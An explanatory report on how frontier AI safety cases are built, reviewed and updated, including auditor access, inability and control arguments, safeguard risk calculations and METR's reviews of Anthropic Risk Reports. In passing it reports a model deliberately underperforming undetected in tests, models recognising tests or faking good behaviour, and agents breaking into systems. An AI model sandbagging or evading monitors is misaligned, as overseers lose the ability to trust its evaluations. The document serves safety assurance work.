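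Illinois's audit law lets developers forbid auditors to take notes or copies. An assessor who must rely on memory will get details wrong and cannot check a doubtful figure after leaving. If the developer later disputes a finding, the assessor has no record to support it, and a second assessor cannot retrace the work. Keeping the notes on the developer's premises, under the assessor's control, would give nearly the same protection and hinder the assessment much less.

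OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who will work inside the company, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but a company could also use this power to turn away a known critic. At Anthropic, METR researchers on other projects with the company cannot see the embedded team's work, so fewer of the team's colleagues can spot its mistakes. Developers have discussed barring assessors from working at two laboratories at once. That would reduce leaks, but assessors would lose clients and the chance to notice that one company's controls are weaker than another's.

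Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could read material that is too sensitive to share directly and summarize it for the assessor. The Hugging Face investigators' trouble with their own agents is a reason for caution. An assessor who cannot see the original will find it hard to notice when a summary leaves out a key detail, and the developer might be running the model that wrote the summary.

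These methods address the security objection well for documents, records and interviews, which an assessor can study on site without taking anything away. Giving six more people access adds little risk when a company already gives many of its own staff access to the same systems. The objection is stronger for copies of the weights, but an assessor rarely needs to take a copy, since they can also fine-tune the model and work with its activations on the developer's machines.

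Enclaves and guarded rooms do not solve the problem McCandlish described, in which the evidence about a risk is also the trade secret. The practical compromise is to give the full evidence to someone who can keep it confidential and act on it, such as a regulator, and to publish the conclusions. Transluce's full findings will go to a board committee in this way, and the FRONTIER Act would give US officials the same role.

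A developer can still use security as an excuse to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues propose that assessors count a refusal without adequate justification against the company, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. Transluce plans to publish what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can make that judgment themselves.

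## How is a safety case put together?

However much access an assessor has, someone still has to explain why the test scores, logs and interview notes justify releasing the model. In a safety case, the developer writes that explanation as a chain of claims, from "this model is safe enough" down to individual pieces of evidence, so that a reviewer can dispute any single link.

### Working down from the top claim

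*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for building a safety case, adapted from a method that engineers use to trace how each part of a machine could fail.

The developer first defines the system and the decision that the safety case covers. The system includes the model, its filters, the monitoring software, the people who review flagged conversations and the arrangements for withdrawing the model. The decision applies to a particular setting and a fixed period, after which the developer has to argue its case again. For Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, the decision might be to offer it to the public through the company's website for 12 months with its filters on. Releasing the weights for anyone to download would need a different case, because the company could not take them back.

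Next the developer lists the outcomes it must prevent. "Heron will not cause a catastrophe" is too vague to test, so the developer replaces it with statements such as "Heron will not enable a beginner to make a biological weapon" and "nobody will steal a copy of Heron". It then justifies its assumptions about the setting in which Heron will be used, for example that business customers who fine-tune Heron will follow the terms of service.

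It then divides the system into parts small enough to analyse, such as one Heron agent and the program that monitors it. It argues that no part is likely to cause a listed outcome alone, and finally that the parts are unlikely to cause one together. A developer could easily neglect that last step, but analysing one agent at a time would have missed how agents in AISI's July 2026 tests reused what earlier ones had left behind.

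A safety case also needs a standard for "safe enough". Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues want the chance of a catastrophe during the period to stay below a threshold, such as 0.1%. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, instead used the phrase "unacceptable cyber risk" because they thought nobody could yet reliably measure frontier AI risk against a number. Their wording leaves room for interpretation, but a number can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Developers also have to choose how much to claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that a developer can claim with little confidence that a model poses no cyber risk, or claim with more confidence only that large losses are unlikely.

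When a developer divides a claim into smaller ones, it assumes that the list of smaller claims is complete and that risks acceptable individually are also acceptable together. If it accepts a 0.1% chance of each of five disasters, the chance of at least one could be as high as 0.5%.

The lowest-level claims are specific enough for evidence to support them directly. The evidence might be a test result, a development log, an expert's opinion or an outside review. The developer also records defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. Suppose the developer claims that Heron cannot coach a beginner in laboratory work and cites its low score on biology questions. A tester might show that Heron did coach a beginner through a difficult step, which contradicts the claim. A reviewer might find that the scoring software marked long answers wrong, which discredits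 the evidence. Or the score may be accurate but not support the claim, because multiple-choice questions don't test coaching.

Under the method Barrett and colleagues use, an unanswered doubt about a claim leaves that claim unsupported, along with every higher-level claim that depends on it. If a minor doubt remains despite efforts to resolve it, somebody has to assess the resulting risk and explicitly accept it.

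### Two ways to draw the argument

Safety engineers often draw the chain as a tree, which makes gaps easier to see than in prose. Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), the simpler of the two common notations, has three main elements. A claim is a statement about the world, evidence is the data that supports it, and an argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim above.

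Goemans and colleagues mostly use two kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as when the developer treats hacking and biological weapons separately. Substitution replaces a claim that can't be tested directly with one that can, as when "Heron is bad at finding software flaws" becomes "Heron fails this set of flaw-finding exercises". Each step depends on an assumption, called a side-claim, that the developer writes beside it. In these examples, the side-claims are that the parts cover everything and that the exercises resemble real software.

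Goal structuring notation (GSN) has six elements. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how the developer divides one goal into smaller ones, and a solution points to evidence such as a test report. The other three record context, assumptions and justifications. One kind of connector links a goal to whatever supports it, and another links it to its context. Heron's tree would start with the goal "Heron does not cause a catastrophe", with the context "company website, 12 months, filters on" beside it. Below that would come the strategy "consider each harm separately", then a goal for each harm, and test reports at the bottom. GSN is well established in defence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites 2014 evidence that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases written in GSN.

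Neither notation guarantees sound reasoning. A developer can draw a tidy tree in which "uplift" has a weaker meaning lower down than it does near the top. It can also try to prove that a model lacks an ability by citing a test whose designers had assumed that AI systems lack it.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sort the arguments a developer can make into four kinds, in the order they expect developers to need them as models improve.

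In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The developer must list the ways someone could use the model to cause the harm, and choose safe exercises that stand in for the dangerous tasks. It then has to show that the model fails those exercises after a serious attempt to elicit its abilities, including fine-tuning on examples of people doing the work. The argument is stronger if the model fails even an easy version of a task, because a new software tool is then less likely to enable it to do the dangerous version.

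Inability arguments are the easiest to make and can be very strong, but they weaken as models improve. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues expected that AI able to automate half of the mental work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities, such as earning money and copying itself across the internet. AISI's 2026 conclusion that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of better programming supports this expectation. A developer may be unable to build a first-rate programming model without also making it good at hacking.

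In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm but claims that measures such as filters, isolation from the internet and a second model that monitors the first prevent it. The evidence comes from a red team that assumes the worst about the user, the model or both, and tries to defeat the measures. The developer must also show that the weights are secure against theft. The red team has some advantages over a real attacker, since it knows what the measures are and can try repeatedly. But a sufficiently capable model might find a way round the measures that the red team would not think of, or produce work that people cannot easily check.

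In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not cause the harm even if it had the chance. The developer needs reliable evidence of good behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, and a reason to expect that behaviour to continue after release. Clean test runs can't rule out rare failures, as the 3/n calculation showed. Behaviour may also change if conditions change, and in the worst case a model behaves well only while it expects misbehaviour to fail. A developer can reduce these risks by releasing the model in stages and by having several models check one another, so that one failure does little damage. It must then rule out anything that could make all the models fail at once. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues thought that a cautious argument of this kind for advanced AI would probably need fundamental research advances.

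A deference argument relies on a credible AI adviser's judgment that the model is safe. The developer must first make a trustworthiness argument for the adviser, with all the difficulties that involves. In 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues considered AI systems far from credible enough for this role.

Google DeepMind has adopted part of this scheme. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates inability cases from control cases, and calls for explicit measures against misuse once a model has dangerous abilities.

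### A worked inability case: hacking

Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for an inability case about hacking, which can be filled in for Heron. The top claim is that releasing Heron poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer splits this into two claims, one about conventional attacks, which people understand well enough to test for, and one about novel attacks, which nobody can describe in advance.

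For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, a person without technical training uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer concentrates on the easiest dangerous uses, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

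It then chooses proxy tasks, exercises whose results should predict performance in the real activity. The template has two sets of "capture the flag" puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. To set the pass mark, the developer measures how well apprentices do on the same puzzles with only an internet search. Suppose they solve 12 of the 40 flaw-finding puzzles on average, and Heron solves 7. If Heron also falls short on the exploitation puzzles, the developer concludes that it cannot lift a non-expert to an apprentice's level, and therefore that it poses no unacceptable risk of conventional attacks.

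Each link can break separately.

| Link | What the developer must show | How it could break |
|---|---|---|
| From the top claim to risk models | The list includes the easiest dangerous uses | Governments keep some attack methods secret, so an easier route may be missing |
| From risk model to proxy tasks | Failing the puzzles means being unable to help with a real attack | Staff under pressure to release may pick puzzles that Heron does badly, and separate scores may miss skills that matter in combination |
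| From proxy tasks to pass mark | The apprentices' scores mark the point at which Heron becomes useful to an attacker | Volunteers in a study may be less determined than real attackers |
| From pass mark to test result | The testers drew out Heron's full ability | Attackers may have better tools or training examples, or Heron may underperform on purpose |

For novel attacks, the safety case relies instead on the developer's promise to watch for them, revise the case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues caution that harm could spread faster than the monitoring can catch it, and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product.

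Test results since 2024 have undermined the inability argument for leading models. Claude Mythos Preview and both Astra models have taken over AISI's simulated company networks, so the argument fails for them at the test result, however strong its other steps are. In the template, Goemans and colleagues also thought the models of 2024 very unlikely to be capable of deliberately underperforming, but GPT-6 Astra did this undetected in OpenAI's experiment. The template still works for weaker models and for harms where a leading model's scores remain low.

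### Its replacement: arguing that safeguards hold

Once tests reveal a dangerous ability, the developer has to rely on its safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) claims that a hypothetical assistant with safeguards adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. It considers the threat from a novice with less than $30,000 who spends over two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The assistant refuses harmful requests, and filters screen both requests and answers. The developer checks users' identities, bans repeat offenders, pays for reports of jailbreaks and updates its defences every 24 hours.

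To measure these safeguards, experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Paid red-teamers then try to get useful answers, and the developer records how much time each of them spends per request. Constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks, so the red-teamers keep their accounts and take a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A different team sets the penalty by working out how long a banned user needs to get back in.

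The developer then converts the delay into risk. Suppose Heron 2, the more capable successor to Heron, could coach a novice towards a biological weapon. Without safeguards, a novice making three requests a day would reach 300 requests after 100 days and have a 5% chance of success. If getting 300 answers past the safeguards costs another 200 days, the novice reaches the same 5% only after 300 days. In symbols:

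p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day, and E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards. The chance of success after a given time is p_pre without safeguards and p_post with them.

Most people give up long before 300 days, so delay prevents harm. The expected damage per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage from one success and f(t) the distribution of how long people keep trying. For Heron 2, suppose that ten people a year make an attempt, that nine give up after 100 days and one after 300, and that each success does $1 billion of damage.

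| | No model | Heron 2 without safeguards | Heron 2 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after 100 days | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of success after 300 days | 2% | 15% | 5% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.065 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Expected damage per year | $65 million | $600 million | $140 million |

Heron 2 would add $535 million a year to expected damage without safeguards and $75 million with them. If the developer's limit is $100 million, it may release Heron 2 only with the safeguards. But if 20 people a year made an attempt instead of ten, the model would add $150 million even with safeguards, which is over the limit. Nobody knows the number of attempts that accurately, and Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Still, a reviewer can see from it that the decision depends on the estimated number of attempts,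 which a statement that the safeguards are strong would not reveal.

The developer also needs a plan in case the safeguards fail. In the example, the red team keeps searching for weaknesses after release, and the developer promises to correct any dangerous ones within a month, by restricting access if necessary. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues simulated what would happen if a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard suddenly appeared. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices need time to make use of the model's help, so a month's delay would be tolerable.

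The case cites the developer's own policy as evidence that the developer would act within a month. OpenAI's failure to stop its hacking test after the June 2026 alert suggests that a reviewer should ask for more evidence, such as records of rehearsals. The case also assumes that nobody outside the company is likely to remove the safeguards, so it would no longer hold if someone stole the weights.

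Another part of the evidence has weakened since 2025. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues argued for two reasons that the assistant would behave in tests as it does in use. The first was that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, which the result with GPT-6 Astra makes harder to assert. The second, which still has some force, was that a model with bad aims of its own would probably not aim specifically to help novices cause mass harm.

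This type of case fits slow harms best. GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a hardened network within a day, so a month would be far too long to leave a jailbreak open in a model with that skill. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. A developer could limit access to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, or argue that defenders using the model will repair systems faster than attackers can exploit them. The second argument would need evidence about how quickly hospitals and utilities install repairs.

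### How confidence combines

Suppose the developer's conclusion depends on three claims, all of which must be true, and reviewers are 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, confidence in all three together is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

If a safety case depends on three independent claims, each held with 95% confidence, confidence that all three are true is about 86% (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Claims in a safety case are seldom independent, since the same staff, budget and test results often lie behind several of them. But the chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, here 5% + 5% + 5% = 15%. Confidence in all three is therefore at least 85%, however the claims are related, and at most 95%, the confidence in any one of them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, includes both the rule for multiplying confidences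 and the rule for adding doubts.

The remaining 14% or so is doubt about the argument, not the probability of disaster, because a model can be harmless even if its developer has failed to prove it.

Small doubts about the parts of a safety case can add up to a large doubt about the whole. Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a fragment of the hacking template, an expanded version of the promise to deal with novel attacks. The developer claims that it would detect such an attack within one day, revise its safety case within five more and take the model offline within one more. The fragment has seven components, and a full safety case has many more. The seven are these three claims, a side-claim about the evidence for each and a side-claim that no time passes between the stages. To be 95% confident that the model would be offline within seven days, a reviewer would need about 99.3%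 confidence in every component. With lower confidence in the components, such as 60% that monitoring catches every novel attack within a day, multiplication gave about 20% for the whole and the sum of doubts gave a guaranteed minimum of zero.

Many safety engineers distrust such calculations. In one set of interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view. Under both rules, every claim that the developer adds lowers the total, so a careful developer that writes out its assumptions scores worse than one that leaves them unstated. The figures are more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than for deciding whether to release a model. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) has since proposed a method that accounts for how independent and varied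 the smaller claims are.

A developer can raise confidence in a conclusion by making two separate arguments for it, either of which would be enough. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and they are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both are wrong, so confidence is 99%. Engineers call this a multi-legged argument. Littlewood and Wright's *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* compares the informal reasoning to the case for using several versions of a program, in the hope that they will not all fail together.

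The benefit shrinks if the arguments share an assumption. Suppose the developer argues that Heron is too weak to coach a beginner, and separately that Heron refuses when asked. Both arguments assume that Heron behaves in tests as it does in use. If there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false, and both arguments fail without it, they cannot justify more than 95% confidence, however many similar arguments the developer adds. If each argument also has an independent 10% chance of failing for other reasons, the two together justify about 94% confidence (0.95 × 0.99). To get above 95%, the developer would have to test the assumption itself or find an argument that does not need it, such as one based on a physical barrier that works however the model behaves.

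*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) found the same problem in estimates of very unlikely disasters, using the risk calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as a test. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious error, and a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall chance is about 11 in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of an error, so further work on the original calculation would barely reduce it.

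The same caution applies to the confidence figures. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model, to play different kinds of expert and estimate how likely each recorded doubt about the hacking template was to be valid. For seven of the eight doubts, the answers averaged between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that a model would scheme to hide its abilities, averaged 19%. Repeating the exercise gave similar results, which Barrett and colleagues counted as an advantage. But copies of one model have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people would be.

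### The York critique

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York object to how AI researchers have built safety cases. They point out that sketches of AI safety cases take much of their authority from the use of safety cases in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The experience of those fields is no reason to trust an AI safety case built without their methods.

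The York researchers object mainly to the timing of the AI sketches, in which a developer mostly argues that a finished model is safe to release because tests have not found it doing anything dangerous. An aircraft maker also tests its aircraft, but relies mainly on the engineering decisions it made to reduce danger throughout development. The researchers warn that a case written only at the end can become "paper safety", an exercise that confirms a decision the company has already made.

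The York researchers also find faults in the details. In the hacking template, Goemans and colleagues attach evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks, with no argument for why it is enough. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggest turning parts of safety cases into fixed rules where possible, although a safety case is meant to fit the argument to the particular system. The sketches also leave unclear what counts as a hazard. For example, the York researchers ask whether a wrong goal learned in training becomes a hazard only when it could cost billions of dollars.

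One proposal bases the safety case on risk management that starts before training. The developer identifies the events that could cause harm, removes the causes it can and reduces the likelihood or severity of the rest. It records each hazard and its treatment in a log, and a named person decides whether to accept the risk that remains. British safety regulation supplies a standard for that decision. The risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the developer may stop reducing the risk only when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

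In their example, a model knows about dangerous weapons because its training data covers the subject, and the developer cannot remove all of that material from so large a dataset. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse, acknowledges that this training is imperfect, and adds another safeguard to catch what gets through. The York researchers then draw a GSN tree for two hazards, weapons-related abilities and a model that deceives its developers. Under each hazard, the developer presents the controls it applies during development, at release and afterwards. A similar case for Heron would have to cover its six weeks of untested internal use.

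### How far the sketches can answer

Defenders of the sketches can reply that nobody offered them as complete safety cases. Buhl and colleagues did not claim that their outline would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems. Goemans and colleagues called theirs a proof of concept and left the other harms outside its scope. They also thought it was not feasible at the time to make a full case for frontier AI, covering every risk across a system's life.

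The sketches also cover the period after release better than the critique suggests. Goemans and colleagues include monitoring and a procedure for revising the case. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues make continuous red-teaming part of their argument and describe a safety case as an ongoing process.

Others can supply the missing argument about novel attacks, and Barrett and colleagues have already replaced part of that branch with smaller claims and explicit side-claims. Their version also shows that the complaint was justified, because each of the steps it lays out needs about 99.3% confidence.

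The defenders have a weaker answer on development. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues say developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training a model, but they focus on release. This matters little for an inability argument, because a model that cannot cause a harm is safe in that respect however carelessly the company built it. It matters more for the leading models, whose developers now depend on safeguards, containment and alert staff, which they have to prepare before release. OpenAI's agents also caused the Hugging Face incident before they were released.

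The York proposal also has gaps. Its example tree shows where each control fits but doesn't estimate how much risk remains after all of them. The York researchers acknowledge that frontier AI does not yet have an agreed list of hazards, or an industry standard from which a developer could work out what its controls must achieve. They also note that the usual method of weighing probability against severity fails for an existential catastrophe, whose severity seems infinite. They apply the "reasonably practicable" test in that case, but someone still has to judge how much expense and effort would be disproportionate to preventing such a catastrophe.

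The two approaches are compatible. A developer could keep a York-style hazard log from the start of training and use the calculation from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues for the entry on novices and biological weapons. Neither approach yet includes a calculation for the entry on a deceptive model.

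## How would a safety case be reported, reviewed and updated?

A tree of claims or a hazard log has no effect until someone with authority acts on it. Companies and governments could arrange who writes the safety case, who reviews it and who makes decisions based on it in very different ways.

### Publish, file or wait for approval

A law could require a developer to publish its safety case, file it with a regulator, or hold back the model until a regulator has accepted the safety case.

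| | Publish only | File with a regulator | Acceptance before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest existing example | Anthropic's Risk Reports | The EU's Model Report | None for frontier AI |
| Who approves the document | The company's executives | The company | The company, then the regulator |
| Who reads the full text | Selected staff, directors and invited reviewers | The regulator | The regulator |
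| What the public sees | A redacted version | At most a summary | Whatever the law requires |
| Who can challenge it | Any reader, without power to compel an answer | The regulator | The regulator and its assessors |
| What a weak argument leads to | Criticism | Questions, then possibly a fine or a withdrawal order | No release |

Publishing a safety case lets anyone with the right expertise look for mistakes, including academics and rivals whom the developer would not have hired to review it. But the developer decides what to redact, can ignore its critics, and has often released the model before they finish reading.

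A regulator that receives the full text of a safety case can read what the public can't and ask follow-up questions. If it doesn't respond publicly, though, outsiders can't tell whether it found the argument sound or hasn't read it yet. Its main power is to act after release, which works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

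Under the third design, a weak safety case stops the release, as it can for nuclear plants and offshore platforms in some countries. The law would need to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. If the developer may then release the model, an understaffed regulator will let some models through without finishing its review. If the developer must wait, understaffing will block releases. Officials would also take the blame for accidents they had allowed, but rarely for benefits lost through delay, so they might demand more proof than the risk warrants.

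Anthropic supports something like the third design for the whole industry. Its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), suggests that third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and "determine which such arguments are adequate". Anthropic has not committed to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

### The EU's Model Report

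Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice already file a document of this kind, called a Safety and Security Model Report. They must give it to the EU's AI Office by the time they put a model with systemic risk on the market, or up to 15 business days later if they first send an interim version that includes their reasons for going ahead. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. They have to publish only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

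In the report, the developer describes the model's design, abilities, tendencies and expected uses. It must then justify its decision to proceed by explaining why the systemic risks are acceptable, what safety margin it allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate this justification. It also explains how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced that decision.

In the rest of the report, the developer documents its tests and safeguards as evidence, and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use these samples to check whether an answer that the developer marked as a failure really looks like one. The developer also attaches any reports from external evaluators, or explains why it used none.

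The reasons for proceeding come close to a safety case. Buhl and colleagues say a safety case must be an argument about outcomes, so a list of the tests a developer ran does not qualify, and the Code does require the developer to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. But it does not require the developer to split its justification into claims, tie each claim to evidence or record the doubts it could not resolve. The developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, could write that Heron scored below the threshold on biology questions and that the risk is therefore acceptable. Officials would have to spot the weakness of that test themselves, and Heron could already be on sale by the time they challenged the reasoning.

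### Anthropic's Risk Reports

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which examined the risk that the company's deployed models would take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but "not fully negligible", and published an internal review and a review by METR alongside the report. Anthropic published its first formal Risk Report in February 2026 and its second, which is 186 pages long, on August 14.

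Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing a model. Its own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide what to do about the models. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in Anthropic that can appoint some of its directors. The board and the Trust must give their own approval only if Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

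At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the final report without redactions, so a sizeable group is informed enough to challenge the company's executives. Anthropic discloses every redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason for each.

The policy requires a full outside review only when the models have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so extensive that a public reader could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. Anthropic's own officers or governing bodies decide whether both conditions hold. Reviewers may disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that after METR investigated Anthropic's research this autumn, METR staff member Ajeya Cotra thought that "dramatic acceleration", one of the two ways to cross the threshold, had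 apparently already happened. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time.

The section on misalignment, meaning aims or habits that conflict with what the developer intended, is the part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) most like a safety case. According to the report's contents list, the section rests on eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skill to do harm without anyone noticing. Three more, about the models' dispositions, are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across all settings, and that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.

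Two more claims are that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent or limit a catastrophe if a model misbehaved. The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered the right dangers and that the risk of somebody deliberately building bad aims into a model is low. The company also lists reasons for doubt. For example, its models may have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

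Anthropic's report is a structured argument with evidence and recorded doubts, but it lacks other parts of a safety case. Anthropic rates risks as "low" or "very low" but sets no fixed level that would rule out release. The report covers models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication, so Anthropic deploys many of them before it publishes the argument. The executives who accept the argument also run the company that wrote it. The report includes an assessment by Claude, which can catch errors but adds little independence when the models being assessed are also Claude.

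### METR's review of the August report

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback. They had agreed to do the review before Anthropic gave METR employee-like access.

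METR's best guess was that Anthropic had correctly judged the risk from its July 2026 models to be low. The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves.

In the terms of Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, METR largely accepted the inability argument and gave much less weight to the control and trustworthiness arguments. If Anthropic repeated the same safeguards and alignment tests for a stronger successor, METR would therefore have much less reason to agree.

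Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there were one. That doubt reduces the value of the reassuring result. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that Anthropic's methods would produce a reassuring report 95% of the time if the risk were low. If they would also do so 60% of the time when the risk was high, Bayes' rule gives:

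P(high risk | reassuring report) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 14%

So the 186-page report would lower the reader's estimate of the chance of high risk only from 20% to 14%. If the methods missed a high risk 10% of the time, the same report would lower it to about 3%. A developer can therefore make its case much stronger by showing that its tests catch problems, for example by planting a known fault in a model and checking whether the testers find it.

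METR read a version of the report with examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have had too much confidence in the claim that safeguards would limit the damage. Publication alone could not have corrected this mistake, because critics without the internal text had no way to discover it.

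METR (2026) had already reached a similar verdict on another argument in May, when it reviewed the February report's section on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

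In both reviews, METR accepted the conclusion but found the argument inadequate. Under Anthropic's policy, the company can keep the conclusion and use the criticism to improve its next report. It also expected to revise the February report in response. If a regulator had to accept the argument before release, it would have had to send both back, because the developer would carry the burden of proof. That might have delayed models that METR thought were low-risk, but it would also have given Anthropic a strong incentive to fix the survey before release.

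The August review appeared 67 days after the public report, and by October Anthropic had finished training three newer models. Under the policy, reviewers in a full external review should comment within 30 days, which is faster, but a company could still start using a new model in that time.

### When to reopen the case

A developer should reopen a safety case whenever a change removes a reason for believing one of its claims. Further training can give a model an ability that earlier tests did not find. Better software or a larger budget can do the same without any change to the weights. New users matter when the argument depends on who the users are. If Heron 2's developer had justified its release by saying that only vetted security firms could use it, the developer would need a new argument to open it to the public.

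Buhl and colleagues suggest building a margin into the original case so that small changes do not reopen it. In their illustration, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better tools and prompting, and for extra training that uses up to a tenth of the original computing power. Beyond that, it must write a new case. For a Heron trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the training margin would be 3 × 10^25 operations. The developer has to add up its updates, because three of 4% each would together exceed the margin.

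The EU Code has the broader set of triggers. A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reason to think the report's justification no longer holds, for example because the model has gained tools, people are using it differently, a similar model has caused a serious incident, or researchers have found better tests. If the signatory is deliberately changing the model, it must finish updating the report before customers get the change. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exemptions, and give the AI Office each new version within five business days.

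Anthropic's triggers mostly concern new models. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. When it analysed Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and concluded that it had to speed up its work on safeguards. It generally reports changes to its safeguards in the next Risk Report, which could be six months away.

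New evidence about existing models and safeguards led to the most important revisions in August. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because its models had broken into real systems during tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company also revised its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, after discovering an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that the assessment had relied on to detect dangerous conversations.

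### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case links each claim to a measurement that the developer monitors while the model is in use. If the measurement crosses a preset limit, software marks the claim, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported. A named person must then repair the argument, restrict the model or explicitly accept the added risk.

For Heron 2, the developer could reuse the claims from the worked example in the previous section. There, the developer set a limit of $100 million a year on the expected damage added by the model, and each person attempting an attack added $7.5 million to that damage.

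| Claim | Indicator | What reopens the case |
|---|---|---|
| Getting 300 answers past the safeguards costs a novice 200 days | Time that paid testers need for each useful answer | The time falls by a quarter |
| About ten people a year attempt an attack | An estimate based on accounts banned for seeking weapons help | The estimate reaches 14, which would add $105 million |
| The developer closes dangerous jailbreaks within a month | Days that each reported jailbreak stays open | Any jailbreak stays open for more than 30 days |
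| Nobody has copied the weights | Alarms on large transfers of data out of the company | Any alarm that staff cannot explain |

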